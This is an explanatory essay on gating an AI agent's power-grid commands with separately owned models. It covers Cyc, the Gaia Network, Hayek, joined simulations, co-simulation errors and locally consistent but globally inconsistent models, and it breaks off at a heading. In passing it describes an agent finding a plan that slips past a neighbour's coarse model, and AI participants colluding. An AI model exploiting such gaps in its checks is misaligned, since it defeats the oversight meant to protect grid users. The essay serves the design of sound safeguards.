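Their example is a box with two rows of three compartments, containing two balls. Mr Blue looks in from the short side and can see a ball on the left, on the right, or both. Mr Pink looks in from the long side and can also see one in the centre. Neither can judge depth, so two balls in line look like one. Mr Blue has three possible views and Mr Pink has six, which makes 18 pairs. They cannot both see only one ball, because the two balls would then have to be in the same compartment. This rules out 6 pairs and leaves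 12. If Mr Blue sees a ball only on the left, and Mr Pink sees none in the centre, then Mr Pink must see one on the left and one on the right. Reaching this conclusion requires facts from both viewpoints, but not a map of the whole box.

The same method can express a safety rule for line 12. In the operator's context, the line will be either "on" or "off" after the command. In the contractor's context, the line has either "people" or "nobody" on it. The rule forbids combining "on" with "people". While the crew is at work, the rule leaves only "off" in the operator's context, so the check blocks the command. Once the crew has signed off at five o'clock, the same command passes. The operator doesn't need a model of the crew and the contractor doesn't need power-flow equations, but someone has to write the rule that connects the two contexts. Without that rule, all four combinations remain possible,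 and a check routed to the operator alone would pass the command at three.

Even correct rules may leave something undecided. If both observers see a ball on the left and a ball on the right, the balls could lie on either of two diagonals, and the observers cannot tell which by comparing what they see. Ghidini and Giunchiglia compare this to linked databases that different organizations developed independently, which are like views of one ideal database that is often impossible, or very complex, to reconstruct. For a safety check, one diagonal might be harmless and the other dangerous, even though every local report is true.

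Cyc's developers first put every fact and rule into one flat world, but new ones became harder and harder to fit in. So in 1989, when the database had more than 100,000 rules, they divided it into hundreds of contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory must be internally consistent but may conflict with others. *Microtheories*, a short account of the design, gives the example of a naive theory of physics alongside a formal one.

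Lenat reports that bringing a statement from one context into another, which the developers called "lifting", took so much computation that they allowed only trivial cases. As a result, the system missed some conclusions. For example, one context might contain the rule that a line with people on it must stay off, and another the fact that two people are on line 12. If a question came up in a third context that could not import both, the system would not detect that switching the line on breaks the rule. The developers also had trouble deciding which context a question belonged to, which is the same problem a directory has to solve.

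A single organization maintained all of this. Doug foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, explains that users choose which general contexts their project will draw on and can keep different customers' data apart. A single model can therefore hold rules that are true only locally, so the case for separate maintainers has to depend on who is best placed to notice and correct a wrong rule.

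### The Gaia Network

Rafael Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a network of separately maintained models in *Gaia Network* (2023) as a more practical route to the goals of the Open Agency Architecture. They compare it to the web, except that people and organizations would publish causal models of the parts of the world they know best instead of pages.

A machine-readable description, called a context, ties each model to a target, such as a particular farm field. The context serves as the model's address and records which sensors and data the model reads, which equipment its outputs control, and how these inputs and outputs connect to its internal variables. A target can also be a whole class, such as all farms. If a hundred farms estimate how much drought reduces their yields, a model of the class can combine the estimates, and the next farm can start from the combined estimate.

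Several models may describe the same target, and the network does not make any of them official. Users choose whichever predicts best for them. A shared protocol lets them publish models and plans, find other people's models, and ask what a plan would probably lead to. The protocol requires only that every model has a context and supports at least approximate Bayesian inference, so that others can read its contents as probabilities and update them on new evidence.

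The proposal also replaces the one large feedback loop of davidad's plan with many small ones. Each target has one agent that makes observations, updates the model, and recommends or takes actions, so its predictions are soon checked against the results. Kaufmann and colleagues expect this to make confusion and deception harder to sustain than in a single loop for all of civilization.

In a follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), Kaufmann suggests using the network to check AI systems' actions. Programs called decision engines would query the relevant models, simulate the action, and compare the outcome with preferences and safety limits that users had already shared for other purposes. Safety would be a by-product of tools that farmers and companies want anyway. This would save a lot of money, but there would be more models where someone profits from good predictions, which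 may not be where an AI's mistakes do the most harm.

Nodes could also give different answers to the same question, because they may weight the same published estimates differently. Suppose one study puts the chance of crop failure under a new planting scheme at 4% and another puts it at 12%. A node that gives the first study three times the weight gets 6%, while a node with the opposite weights gets 10%. If the specification allows at most 8%, the scheme passes at the first node and fails at the second.

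Kaufmann expects the nodes to converge as they learn which weights work. The original proposal adds that the network keeps every past contribution, so users can reduce the weight of bad ones and recover what was there before. It calls this a heuristic argument and identifies one way it can fail. A model that gives something a probability of exactly zero will never change its estimate, whatever the evidence. A model does this implicitly when its structure leaves out a possibility, as a network model with no hospital in it does. Eventual convergence is also less reassuring in a safety check than in science, because restoring an earlier model does not undo an action that the bad one allowed.

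### What the prototype tested

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each node covered one piece of land. It selected a suitable model and data, estimated the model's parameters, predicted the land's future state and, if the model supported it, recommended actions. It then shared its estimates with other nodes. Digital Gaia worked with Savimbo, an organization that manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Fangorn combined reports from the projects with satellite data to assess the projects' past and future performance for donors, investors and buyers of environmental credits.

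The developers expected the network to grow in four steps. The first farmers would get useful results from models based on published research, and their data would then improve the estimates for everyone. The remaining uncertainty would attract scientists to refine the models, which would finally spread to related fields, such as greenhouses and their energy use. The developers say the pilot validated the first two steps and that its users keep asking for a production version. This shows demand, but not how often the predictions were right, and the pilot was for measuring environmental projects, not checking an AI's actions.

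The developers say they did not fully implement or validate either the economic system that would reward useful contributions or the trust models that nodes would use to judge each other's contributions. They considered neither crucial for a small, controlled pilot. A safety check would need the trust models, though, because the network relies on them to filter out false or malicious contributions. *Gaia Network* also leaves open whether messages between models are enough to trace an error to its source, and how to prevent AI participants from colluding. As of January 2024, nobody had deployed the network on a large scale.

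One reader found the Gaia proposal very confusing because it had so few concrete examples. The reader asked for a story about a particular person, real or invented, with a particular problem that Gaia would solve, having tried to read everything the post linked to and still been unable to make one up. One of the proposers had listed some possible agents, such as one that decides when to store electricity and when to use it, but conceded that joining would bring little or no advantage while the network was small. This proposer preferred to let startups build useful models separately and agree on a protocol later.

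Another proposer answered with an example from the company's own work. Donors and credit buyers invest too little because they cannot see why a closed system assumed that a hectare had captured a certain amount of carbon. Connected local models could let buyers verify the reasons without exposing the farmers' data. The primer then added more detailed cases, including a geneticist testing a new strain of maize and a farm manager deciding what to plant.

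These cases are the examples requested, but they don't explain why an AI company would submit its agents' commands to the network. A second sceptic raised this question after reading the primer, and also doubted that scientists who barely know Bayesian methods would reorganize their work around them. According to the reply, the odds of overall success were indeed low, but every safety plan faces the same difficulty, and AI companies might become convinced that the approach was safe or come under economic pressure to adopt it.

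### Hayek's case for local knowledge

The classic argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, opposed the idea that one authority could plan a whole economy efficiently. The argument has four premises:

- The relevant knowledge is scattered. Each person has some of it, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradict each other. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.
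- It changes all the time. Production continues because people make new arrangements every day, such as finding another supplier when the first one fails to deliver.
- Much of it cannot enter statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. Later writers, including Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, add that some of it is tacit, meaning that people find it hard to put into words.
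- Local people can coordinate without a central plan, because prices tell them what they need to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economize, though few of them know why.

Hayek concludes from the first three premises that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". The fourth premise is needed because that person cannot see the wider economy. Hayek concedes that for scientific knowledge, a group of well-chosen experts may be in the best position, although someone still has to choose them.

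The first three premises apply well to the hospital's generator. Only the staff know its condition, that condition may change by tomorrow, and the operator's single figure for the hospital's demand leaves it out, as the statistics Hayek describes would. The concession applies too, since the equations for power flow are the same everywhere and a central team can maintain them. These points favour maintaining the equations centrally and the facts locally.

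The fourth premise does not hold for safety models, because no price rises when one is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of serious harm from a type of action at 0.1% when it is really 1%. After 100 such actions, there is still a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none has caused serious harm, in which case the model's record would look perfect.

The feedback that local maintainers do get is mostly about false blocks. People complain about a false block the same day because their work has stopped, but a false pass usually goes unnoticed unless it causes harm. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful. A maintainer who responds to feedback will therefore tend to change the model so that it blocks less. A factory that models its own emissions may also gain by underestimating them, unlike Hayek's shipper, who loses money if he is wrong about the steamers.

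Gaia uses a score based on free energy instead of prices. Free energy is roughly the gap between a model's predictions and the available evidence, and a contribution earns credit by reducing this gap. The score can use ordinary predictions as well as disasters. If the operator's model predicts a load of 92% and the meter reads 97%, the error shows up immediately. This should help with line loads, but it provides little evidence about whether a backup generator will start in an emergency. Each receiving node also calculates the credit for itself, and *Gaia Network* leaves the step from such scores to working prices for later.

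### If AI can gather the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local and tacit knowledge into data that people can send elsewhere, and by letting a central decision-maker process far more of it. Their example is Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers came to decide what each store stocked, using sales data that only the store would once have had.

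Their mathematical model compares a headquarters with N local managers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters coordinates the managers' assets. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters, and K the number of sites whose information headquarters can process. If the managers are alike and their knowledge is transferable, central ownership is better whenever

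λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 50 sites and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if headquarters can process ten sites, but only about 1.2 if it can process all 50. If the knowledge cannot leave the local manager, local ownership does better in the model. The result concerns economic output, not safety, but a check on AI actions also depends on how much local knowledge can be transferred and how much of it the centre can use.

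The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In an essay that the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Would AI enabled communism work*, he argues from Hayek's point about statistics that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge. That seems too strong for knowledge that sensors or written records can capture. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept that AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, that distance can make central decisions too slow, and that the law may require people to decide. Rare situations matter a great deal for safety checks, because many of the harms they should prevent are rare.

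Easier formalization also helps local maintainers. According to Lenat's *CYC* (1995), Cyc's developers wrote about a million rules by hand in 100 person-years. Fangorn's developers had GPT-4 turn expert advice, research papers and field reports into model code. A hospital engineer could use such a tool to write a model of the backup supply without learning a formal language. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb makes a more general point in reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, arguing that headquarters has tacit knowledge too and that AI could spread it, so that a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does.

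Neither kind of help reveals that the generator failed this morning unless a sensor or a person reports it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers who own their local assets have more reason to learn about local conditions, because they could still use what they learn if they parted from headquarters. The hospital engineer has a comparable reason to keep a local model current if that model can stop a command that would cut the hospital's power. An engineer who only fills in a form for a distant operator, and never sees it change a decision, has much less reason to keep the information current.

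## Running separately owned models together as one simulation

The hospital's model can predict what a power cut would do to the wards, but only the grid operator's model can predict whether switching off line 12 would cause one. In a joined simulation, the operator's model sends its predicted supply to the hospital's model, which sends back its predicted demand, and each organization keeps its model on its own computers. Armed forces have linked training simulators this way since the 1980s and have learned a good deal about what goes wrong.

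### A shared vocabulary and one owner for each value

In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Defense developed the High Level Architecture, a standard for connecting simulators built by different groups. Its developers assumed that no one simulation could serve every purpose (Fujimoto, 2003, *Distributed Simulation Systems*). The engineering association IEEE now maintains the standard as IEEE 1516, and the latest edition (IEEE, 2025) starts from the same premise. That edition also adds a common message protocol, so the members of a joined simulation no longer all have to use communication software from the same supplier.

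Before joining, each member documents which objects and properties its model can supply or receive. The group then agrees on a shared object model, which describes everything that more than one member can see. For the outage, it might list the load on each line, the supply reaching the hospital, and whether the wards have power. The state of the backup generator could remain private, because the hospital's model can use it internally and output only the effect on the wards.

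Only one member at a time may update a given property of a given object. The regional operator might own the status of line 12, while the repair contractor owns a property called "safe to switch on" and transfers it to the operator when the crew signs off at five o'clock. This rule prevents two members from publishing different values for the same property, but it does not prevent an owner from publishing a wrong value.

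### Keeping events in order

Each model has its own clock for simulated time, and a fast model can run ahead of a slow one. Suppose the joined simulation covers 30 seconds. In the operator's model, line 12 opens at second 5 and overloads a neighbouring line. Automatic protection disconnects the neighbouring line at second 10, which cuts the hospital's supply. In the hospital's model, a controller checks for mains power at second 12 and does not check again before the simulation ends. If there is no power, the controller tries to start the backup generator, which fails because it is under repair.

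Now suppose the hospital's model runs faster. It reaches second 12 before any message has arrived, finds the mains on, and continues. At second 20 on its clock, it receives the message that the supply failed at second 10. The test is already over, so the model never tries to start the generator and records no harm. The check approves the command, although processing the events in the correct order would have shown the wards losing power.

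Conservative synchronization prevents this by making a model wait to process an event until no message with an earlier time stamp can arrive. Fujimoto notes that if every model processes its events in time-stamp order, the joined run gives exactly the same results as one computer processing all the events in that order, except possibly when events have identical time stamps. How long a model must wait depends on the other models' lookahead, the guaranteed minimum gap between a sender's clock and the time stamp on any new message it sends. If the protection never acts in less than five seconds, the operator's model can have a lookahead of five seconds.

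| Operator's clock | Earliest possible stamp on a new message | What happens in the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | It may process events before second 5, but has none. |
| 5 | 10 | The message "supply lost at second 10" arrives. The model still waits. |
| 8 | 13 | It processes the loss at second 10, then the test at second 12. The generator fails. |

Making the models wait for each other slows the simulation, especially when their lookahead is short. If both models have the same lookahead, each round of messages advances the simulation by about that amount. Simulating thirty seconds would take 6 rounds with a lookahead of five seconds, but 300 with a lookahead of a tenth of a second. *Exploiting Temporal Uncertainty*, a paper on linking simulators, describes poor performance with little or no lookahead as a well-known weakness of the conservative method. Electrical faults spread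 in fractions of a second, so a grid model's lookahead often has to be short.

Optimistic synchronization lets the hospital's model go ahead immediately while saving copies of its state. When the message stamped 10 arrives, the model returns to its state before second 10, cancels any messages it has sent since then, and runs that period again. This is faster if late messages are rare, but every member needs software that can save and restore its state. Strassburger writes in *HLA-Based Optimistic Synchronization with SLX* that users who connect commercial simulation packages almost always choose the conservative method.

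A gate that used the optimistic method would have to hold the actual command until no member could still roll back. Otherwise, it might open line 12 based on a prediction that a late message then cancelled.

The standard also allows members to process messages as they arrive, without waiting or rolling back. In *Time Management in the High Level Architecture*, Fujimoto associates this unordered delivery with training and ordered delivery with analysis. Unordered delivery is quicker, but members may see events in different orders, and a second run may give a different result. A trainee pilot may never notice these differences, but they would be a problem for an investigator who needs to repeat the check that approved a disastrous command.

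### Exchanging values at fixed steps

Voltages and power flows change continuously, so models of them usually exchange values at set times and run independently in between. Engineers call this co-simulation. *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2018) describes how a program called the orchestrator collects each model's outputs, passes them to the other models as inputs, and sets how far each model advances. Companies like the arrangement because they can keep their equations secret. But during each step, a model has to estimate its inputs from the others, often by holding the last value it received constant.

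Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, shows the effect with two tanks joined by a pipe. The tanks start with volumes of 0.6 and 0.4, and the flow between them equals the difference, 0.2. The first tank's model holds this flow constant during the step. The second tank's model holds the first tank's level constant but recalculates the flow as its own tank fills. Kyllingstad's equations give these results after a single step:

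| Length of step | First tank | Second tank | Total (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.580 | 0.419 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.979 |

With the longer step, 2% of the liquid has disappeared, although neither model contains a mistake. The equivalent loss in a power grid would be power that leaves one region and never reaches the next.

Long steps can also make a simulation unstable. Suppose both models hold the flow constant during a step of length H. The first tank loses H times the difference in volume and the second gains the same amount, which multiplies the difference by 1 − 2H. With a step of 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and the levels even out smoothly, as they would in the real tanks. With a step of 1.2, the factor is −1.4, so the difference goes from 0.2 to −0.28, 0.39, and −0.55, and keeps growing.

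Venkatraman, Khaitan and Ajjarapu (2018), in *Dynamic Co-Simulation Methods for Combined Transmission-Distribution System and Integration Time Step Impact*, measured the same problem in simulated electricity networks. They connected a model of a small high-voltage network to models of the local networks it supplies, switched on a large motor, and compared the voltage dip with a simulation of the whole system in one program. The results matched with steps of 0.006 seconds. With steps of 0.037 seconds, the method that ran the models in parallel became unstable, but a second method, which ran the high-voltage model first and gave its new results to the local models within the same step, stayed stable.

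A shorter step usually solves this problem, but Kyllingstad found that changing the step during a run can itself cause errors. He simulated a weight on a spring, with separate models of the weight and the spring that each tracked the position. In one test, the two models ended up further apart when the program adjusted the step than when it kept the step constant, even though the adjusted steps were never longer than the constant one. Shortening the step while the weight was moving had made permanent an error that would otherwise have cancelled out later. With a different starting speed, the adjusted steps did better. So a gate that switches to shorter steps as soon as something dramatic happens may be switching at a bad moment.

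Another remedy is to repeat each step until the models agree. Gomes and colleagues illustrate the method by calculating a car's speed. From a first guess of 5, successive rounds give 4.441, 4.512, 4.503 and 4.504, and each correction is about an eighth of the previous one. The corrections are guaranteed to shrink only for steps of up to about 1.6 seconds. In tests on a grid with rapidly changing loads, *Transmission-Distribution Co-Simulation* (2019) found that models exchanging values only once per step predicted the wrong power demand, while repeated exchange produced consistent values. Each model must return to the start of the step for every repetition, so this remedy again excludes software that cannot restore an earlier state.

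The choice of which quantities the models exchange also matters. *A Comparison of Multirate Co-Simulation Techniques for Field-Circuit Coupled Problems* (Wiesheu, Schöps and Cortes Garcia, 2026) connected models of electrical circuits to models of the magnetic fields in a coil and a transformer. Sending voltages one way and currents the other was the most robust choice. Sending currents to the field model and a magnetic correction back needed extremely short time steps, and with one common method of calculation it often failed to settle on a solution. So the interface between two models needs its own tests, even when everyone trusts both models.

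### Numbers that mean the same thing

Two models can exchange numbers perfectly and still misunderstand them. The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model, which Andreas Tolk and James Muguira introduced in 2003 and others later extended, separates the connection from the meaning. Its current version has seven levels, starting from zero for no connection at all. Suppose the regional operator sends its neighbour the number 400 as the limit of a line that crosses the border:

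- Level 1, technical: the computers can exchange data.
- Level 2, syntactic: both use the same format, so 400 arrives in the field named "limit".
- Level 3, semantic: both take it to mean 400 megawatts that the line can carry indefinitely, rather than for 20 minutes in an emergency.
- Level 4, pragmatic: each knows what the other's model does with the number, such as disconnecting the line above 400 or only raising an alarm.
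- Level 5, dynamic: each knows how the other's model will change over time as a result, for example that the limit falls as the line heats up.
- Level 6, conceptual: both have documented their assumptions, including what they leave out, and know that these are compatible.

The High Level Architecture handles the first two levels. Its shared object model gives members a place to record the third, but the standard does not prescribe what goes there. The higher levels depend on people from both organizations talking to each other. Weisel (2004), in *Models, Composability, and Validity*, similarly distinguishes between building components that can connect and asking whether the combination makes sense.

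Even writing down one model's assumptions is difficult. In a contest to list the conditions under which a simple model of a falling object holds, the winner found 21, and nobody found more than three quarters of the combined list. A model of a power grid has more assumptions than that. Shared languages can make assumptions easier to compare, but people have to notice the assumptions first.

### Valid parts and an invalid whole

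A joined simulation may still be wrong even if the organizations agree on what every number means and independent experts have validated each model. Mikel Petty and Eric Weisel developed a mathematical theory of this problem in the early 2000s. They treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and combine two models by feeding one function's output into the other. They call a model valid if its outputs are close enough to those of a perfect model. Under these definitions, two valid models can form an invalid combination.

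A joined simulation can wrongly pass an action even when each model meets its own accuracy standard. For example, a grid model might predict a hospital's voltage to within two percentage points, which is accurate enough for the grid model's own purposes, while the hospital's model correctly represents a machine that stops below 90% of normal voltage. If the grid model predicts 91% and the true voltage is 89%, the simulation shows the machine running when it would actually stop.

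A possible fix is for the grid model to send the range from 89% to 93% instead of a single number. The hospital's model can then test the whole range, find that the machine might stop, and block the command. Members would have to report their uncertainty along with their predictions, and the receiving models would have to be able to use it.

The combined error can be bounded for outputs that change gradually. Suppose the first model's error is at most e₁, the second model's own error is at most e₂, and the second model's output changes by at most k for each unit of change in its input. The combined error is then at most k × e₁ + e₂. If the hospital's demand changes by at most 3 kilowatts per percentage point of voltage, a two-point voltage error adds at most 6 kilowatts to the demand model's own error. The machine that stops at 90% has no such k, because a tiny change in voltage can switch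 it off.

When models feed results back to each other, errors must also shrink on each trip around the loop. If each trip multiplies an error by g, and g is below 1, the total can reach 1/(1 − g) times the original error, which is double for a g of 0.5 and ten times for a g of 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the total error has no bound.

*Credibility "for EACH USE"* (Waites, 2021), a message to a biomedical modelling mailing list, gives another favourable case. When a system's rate of change is the sum of two parts, each described by a separate model, running the models alternately gives the right answer apart from an error that shrinks with the time step. In the same exchange, Morse (2021) argues that reports on each component's validation remain useful because they help others find components that might fit together. For a safety check, these reports can only be a first filter. The deciding evidence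 is a comparison of the joined simulation with what actually happened, for the kinds of command that the AI will propose.

Developers have little incentive to emphasize any of this. The US National Academies warned that developers who have engineered models to fit together in one narrow field may present them as a solution to the general problem. For example, a joined simulation's success with planned outages in mild weather is very little evidence that it will work for a storm.

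### When one side's model has more detail

Military simulation has a related difficulty called the fair fight problem. Suppose two tank crews train against each other in linked simulators, but only the first crew's simulator displays trees. The first crew believes it is hidden in a wood, while the second sees a tank in an open field. The second crew wins, but the result doesn't measure either crew's skill. Each simulator may have been good enough for its original purpose, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

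When AI actions are checked against joined models, the risk falls on the region with the less detailed model. Suppose an agent's own region has a detailed model that blocks any plan that would overload one of its lines. The neighbouring region has three lines, each with a limit of 50 megawatts, but its model represents them as one connection with a limit of 150. Half of any power sent across actually takes the first line, which reaches its limit when the total is only 100. An agent looking for an acceptable plan will find that sending 120 megawatts through the neighbour passes the check, even though it would put 60 on the first line.

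The neighbour can fix this without modelling every line. It could keep the single connection and lower its limit to 100 megawatts, provided that the first line never takes more than half the power. A coarse model is safe to join to a detailed one if it errs towards blocking. It will block some safe actions, and those false blocks will affect the region that chose not to add detail.

### Flood planning in Britain and a digital Earth

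Civil infrastructure projects show how these choices work out in practice between organizations. The UK's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) models how a flood could cause failures that spread from one network to another. Mott MacDonald, an engineering firm that worked on it, lists the network owners as Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks. A flooded substation might cut power to a water pumping station and a telephone exchange that are not flooded, and none of the three companies could see that chain of failures in its own records.

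According to the software company CMCL Innovations, CReDo combines records of the companies' equipment with flood data, models of when equipment fails, and a model of the effects on the whole system. By that account, the companies combined their data more than their simulators. They needed a common model to trace a failure from one company to another, but each company remained the source of facts about its own equipment.

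The project mainly delivered a working demonstration, followed by tools for planning investment. Connected Places Catapult's *Unlocking climate resilience through connected digital twins* forecasts benefits of £4.4 billion across water, energy and telecoms by 2080. That figure comes from the organization that leads the project and excludes what the companies spent on preparing, securing and sharing their records. Those costs recur because the records have to stay current.

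A summary from the Energy Networks Association describes a cost-benefit analysis of the follow-on project, CReDo+, that compares a shared model across networks, separate models for each network, and a large general budget for protection. All three are measured against a baseline in which operators ignore knock-on failures. Separate models would also improve on that baseline, so the benefit of joining the networks in one model is only the difference between the shared model and the separate ones.

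The project has since narrowed its focus to electricity and water, under the name Climate Resilience Decision Optimiser. *CReDO+*, by DAFNI, the UK research computing facility taking part in the project, describes a six-month discovery phase and a year of prototyping, both involving the energy and water regulators.

Destination Earth, the European Commission's programme to build digital twins of the planet, has a central organization and far more computing power. According to the European Space Agency's *Europe's digital Earth gets ready to grow user community*, the agency builds the platform for users, the satellite agency Eumetsat runs the data store, and the weather forecasting centre ECMWF develops the first two twins and the software that runs them. Science|Business reports that in the first two phases, ECMWF and more than 100 partner organizations put into operation one twin for adapting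 to climate change and another for extreme weather. The current phase runs from June 2026 to June 2028, according to ECMWF's *Phase three of Destination Earth confirmed* (2026).

A centrally managed project can still use several models. *ClimateDT for Destination Earth*, a project description from DKRZ, Germany's climate computing centre, says that the climate twin runs three, at resolutions of 5 to 10 kilometres. Each couples components for the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice. Two of the three use the same atmosphere model with different ocean models, so comparing their results can show how much a prediction depends on the ocean component. One organization can arrange this fairly easily because it controls the interfaces and the timing.

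Destination Earth also has an easier data problem. Public agencies collect most weather and satellite data to share them, and public budgets pay for the storage. The exact location and weak points of a substation are commercially sensitive and useful to saboteurs, so their owner has good reasons not to share them. Checking grid commands requires both kinds of information, and a joined simulation could take the weather from a central twin and the state of the equipment from its owners. Both projects help people plan, usually with far more time than a control room has, and neither checks an AI's commands.

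### A joined simulation as a gate

To check the command "open line 12", the orchestrator would load the latest measurements into every member's model, add the command and all outages already approved, and run the models forward. The verifier would then test the predicted loads, voltages and effects on customers against the specification. Unlike two routed checks, this would reveal that simultaneous outages of lines 12 and 40 overload a third line. It would also use the hospital's knowledge without giving the operator a list of the hospital's weak points.

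The delay depends on what the check has to predict. To predict where power will flow once the network has settled, the members may need only a handful of rounds to agree, and five rounds at 20 milliseconds each take a tenth of a second. Following the first minute after switching in steps of 0.006 seconds requires 10,000 exchanges, which take more than three minutes at the same speed. Steps of 0.037 seconds would reduce this to about half a minute, but only with a method that stays stable at that step size. Delays of this length are acceptable for planned maintenance but too long for a fault that spreads in seconds. For fast actions, the simulation would have to run in advance to set a range of permitted commands.

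Measurements can also arrive late. In tests that linked simulators of a high-voltage network and a local network, *Real-Time T&D Co-Simulation for Testing Grid Impact of High DER Participation* (2023) found that a voltage change occurring just after one data exchange did not reach the other simulator until the next. The verdict should therefore expire after a set time, and the gate should repeat the check if the network changes before the command takes effect.

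The failure of one member is a bigger problem because, under conservative synchronization, a model that stops sending messages stops all the others. They can no longer rule out receiving an earlier event from it. If each of ten members is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are available together only 99.0% of the time. The gate would be unavailable for about 87 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single model as reliable as each member. Continuing with the missing member's last values would avoid the interruption, but those values describe the network before the command, and the failure may have the same cause as the emergency.

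A better fallback is for each member to give the others a simplified stand-in for its model, with limits strict enough to be safe without live data. The neighbour's stand-in could be the limit of 100 megawatts across the valley, reduced further for any line that might be out of service. The members would have to agree in the shared rules on who takes over the missing member's properties and when the stand-in expires. For a line sagging into dry trees, where waiting is dangerous too, they would also have to name a person who can decide without the simulation.

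## When models that agree locally do not fit together

Several models can agree on everything they share and still describe a world that cannot exist. This is a problem if each organization checks a command against its own model and then confirms that it agrees with its neighbours about everything they both model. Checking this way would take less work than running a joined simulation, which can be slow and stops when one member stops.

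### Three towns and three lines

Suppose power lines A, B and C supply three towns. Town 1 uses lines A and B, town 2 uses B and C, and town 3 uses A and C. Each town needs exactly one of its two lines switched on, because with neither on it has no power, and with both on a short circuit could produce more current than its equipment can interrupt.

An agent proposes to let an automatic controller switch all three lines. Each town has a model based on a trial in which the controller switched only that town's two lines. In every trial, the controller kept exactly one line on at a time and used each line half the time, so each model predicts that the controller will keep doing this with that town's lines. The proposal passes all three towns' checks. The towns then compare their models and find no disagreement. Towns 1 and 2 both expect line B to be on half the time, and the towns that share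 line A or line C also agree on how often it will be on.

But each line is either on or off, so at least two of the three must be in the same state. Those two lines supply one of the towns, which has no power if both are off and a short circuit if both are on. At least one town is therefore always in danger, even though each local check puts the risk at zero.

*On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) gives the underlying example, with three yes-or-no quantities. In two of their eight possible combinations, all three are the same, so no pair differs. In the other six, exactly two pairs differ. The average number of differing pairs therefore can't exceed 2, whatever probabilities the combinations have, but the three models together require an average of 3. So no joint distribution, meaning an assignment of probabilities to the eight combinations,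 reproduces all three models.

At least one model is therefore wrong at every moment, so at least one must be wrong at least a third of the time. Testing the models in pairs would not reveal this. The models of towns 1 and 2 fit together if lines A and C are always in the same state, and only town 3's model rules that out. Each model was also right about its own trial, but no trial included all three lines.

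### When agreement is enough

In 1962, the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved when this can happen. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) states the result in terms of two kinds of consistency. Models are pairwise consistent if, for every two of them, some joint distribution reproduces both, and globally consistent if one joint distribution reproduces them all. Pairwise consistency guarantees global consistency, whatever the probabilities, exactly when the overlaps between the models have an acyclic structure. If the structure contains a cycle, many sets of pairwise consistent models still fit together, but some don't.

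*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a simple test for cycles that is also known from database theory. You cross out any quantity that only one model covers, drop any model whose remaining quantities all appear in another model, and repeat until neither step is possible. If nothing is left, the structure is acyclic. Two models pass the test if one covers storms and the hospital's supply and the other covers that supply and the hospital's generator. The three towns fail immediately because every line appears in two models, so nothing can be crossed out.

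For two overlapping models, *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) explains how to build a joint distribution by "gluing" them along the quantity they share. If the first covers a and b and the second covers b and c, one joint distribution is

p(a, b, c) = p(a, b) × p(b, c) / p(b).

Suppose the supply fails in 2% of switching operations, and half of these failures happen in storms. The hospital's model predicts that the generator fails in 5% of supply failures. The chance of a storm, a supply failure and a generator failure together is then 1% × 0.1% / 2%, or 0.05%. This assumes that, once the supply has failed, the generator is no more likely to fail in a storm than in calm weather. If storm flooding causes all the generator failures, the chance is 0.1%, which also fits both local models. If the specification allows at most 0.08%, the action passes in the first case and is blocked in the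 second. So even with an acyclic structure, a cautious check has to use the worst joint distribution that fits the local models.

Power grids contain many loops because operators want more than one route for electricity. If three neighbouring operators each border the other two, and each models the flows across its own two borders, their models form the same pattern as the three towns. One solution is to add a model that covers all three border flows. This removes the loop from the test because the larger model contains every quantity the smaller ones share. Comparing each local model with the larger one would then expose any conflict. A federation therefore needs a central model only of the quantities that form loops.

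A computer can also test directly whether particular models fit together. *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (2026) treats this as a linear feasibility problem, which means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution with no negative values. The unknowns are the probabilities of the global combinations, and each probability in a local model supplies one equation. The three towns give 8 unknowns and 12 equations. Thirty yes-or-no quantities would give more than a billion unknowns, so listing every combination is practical only for a small interface.

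Mathematicians express the same problem with sheaves. A sheaf attaches data to the regions of a space. If the data agree wherever regions overlap, they combine into exactly one description of the whole, called a global section. Temperature maps of overlapping districts combine this way, but probability distributions often do not. *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (2011) shows that local distributions have a global section exactly when one joint distribution reproduces them all.

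This work comes from quantum physics, where some quantities cannot be measured together. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes the general pattern as data that are "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent", and notes that it also occurs in databases and in systems of constraints. The paper compares the inconsistency to a twist in a space. For example, any short stretch of a Möbius strip looks like an ordinary band, and the twist shows only when the strip is followed all the way round.

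### Contracts between models

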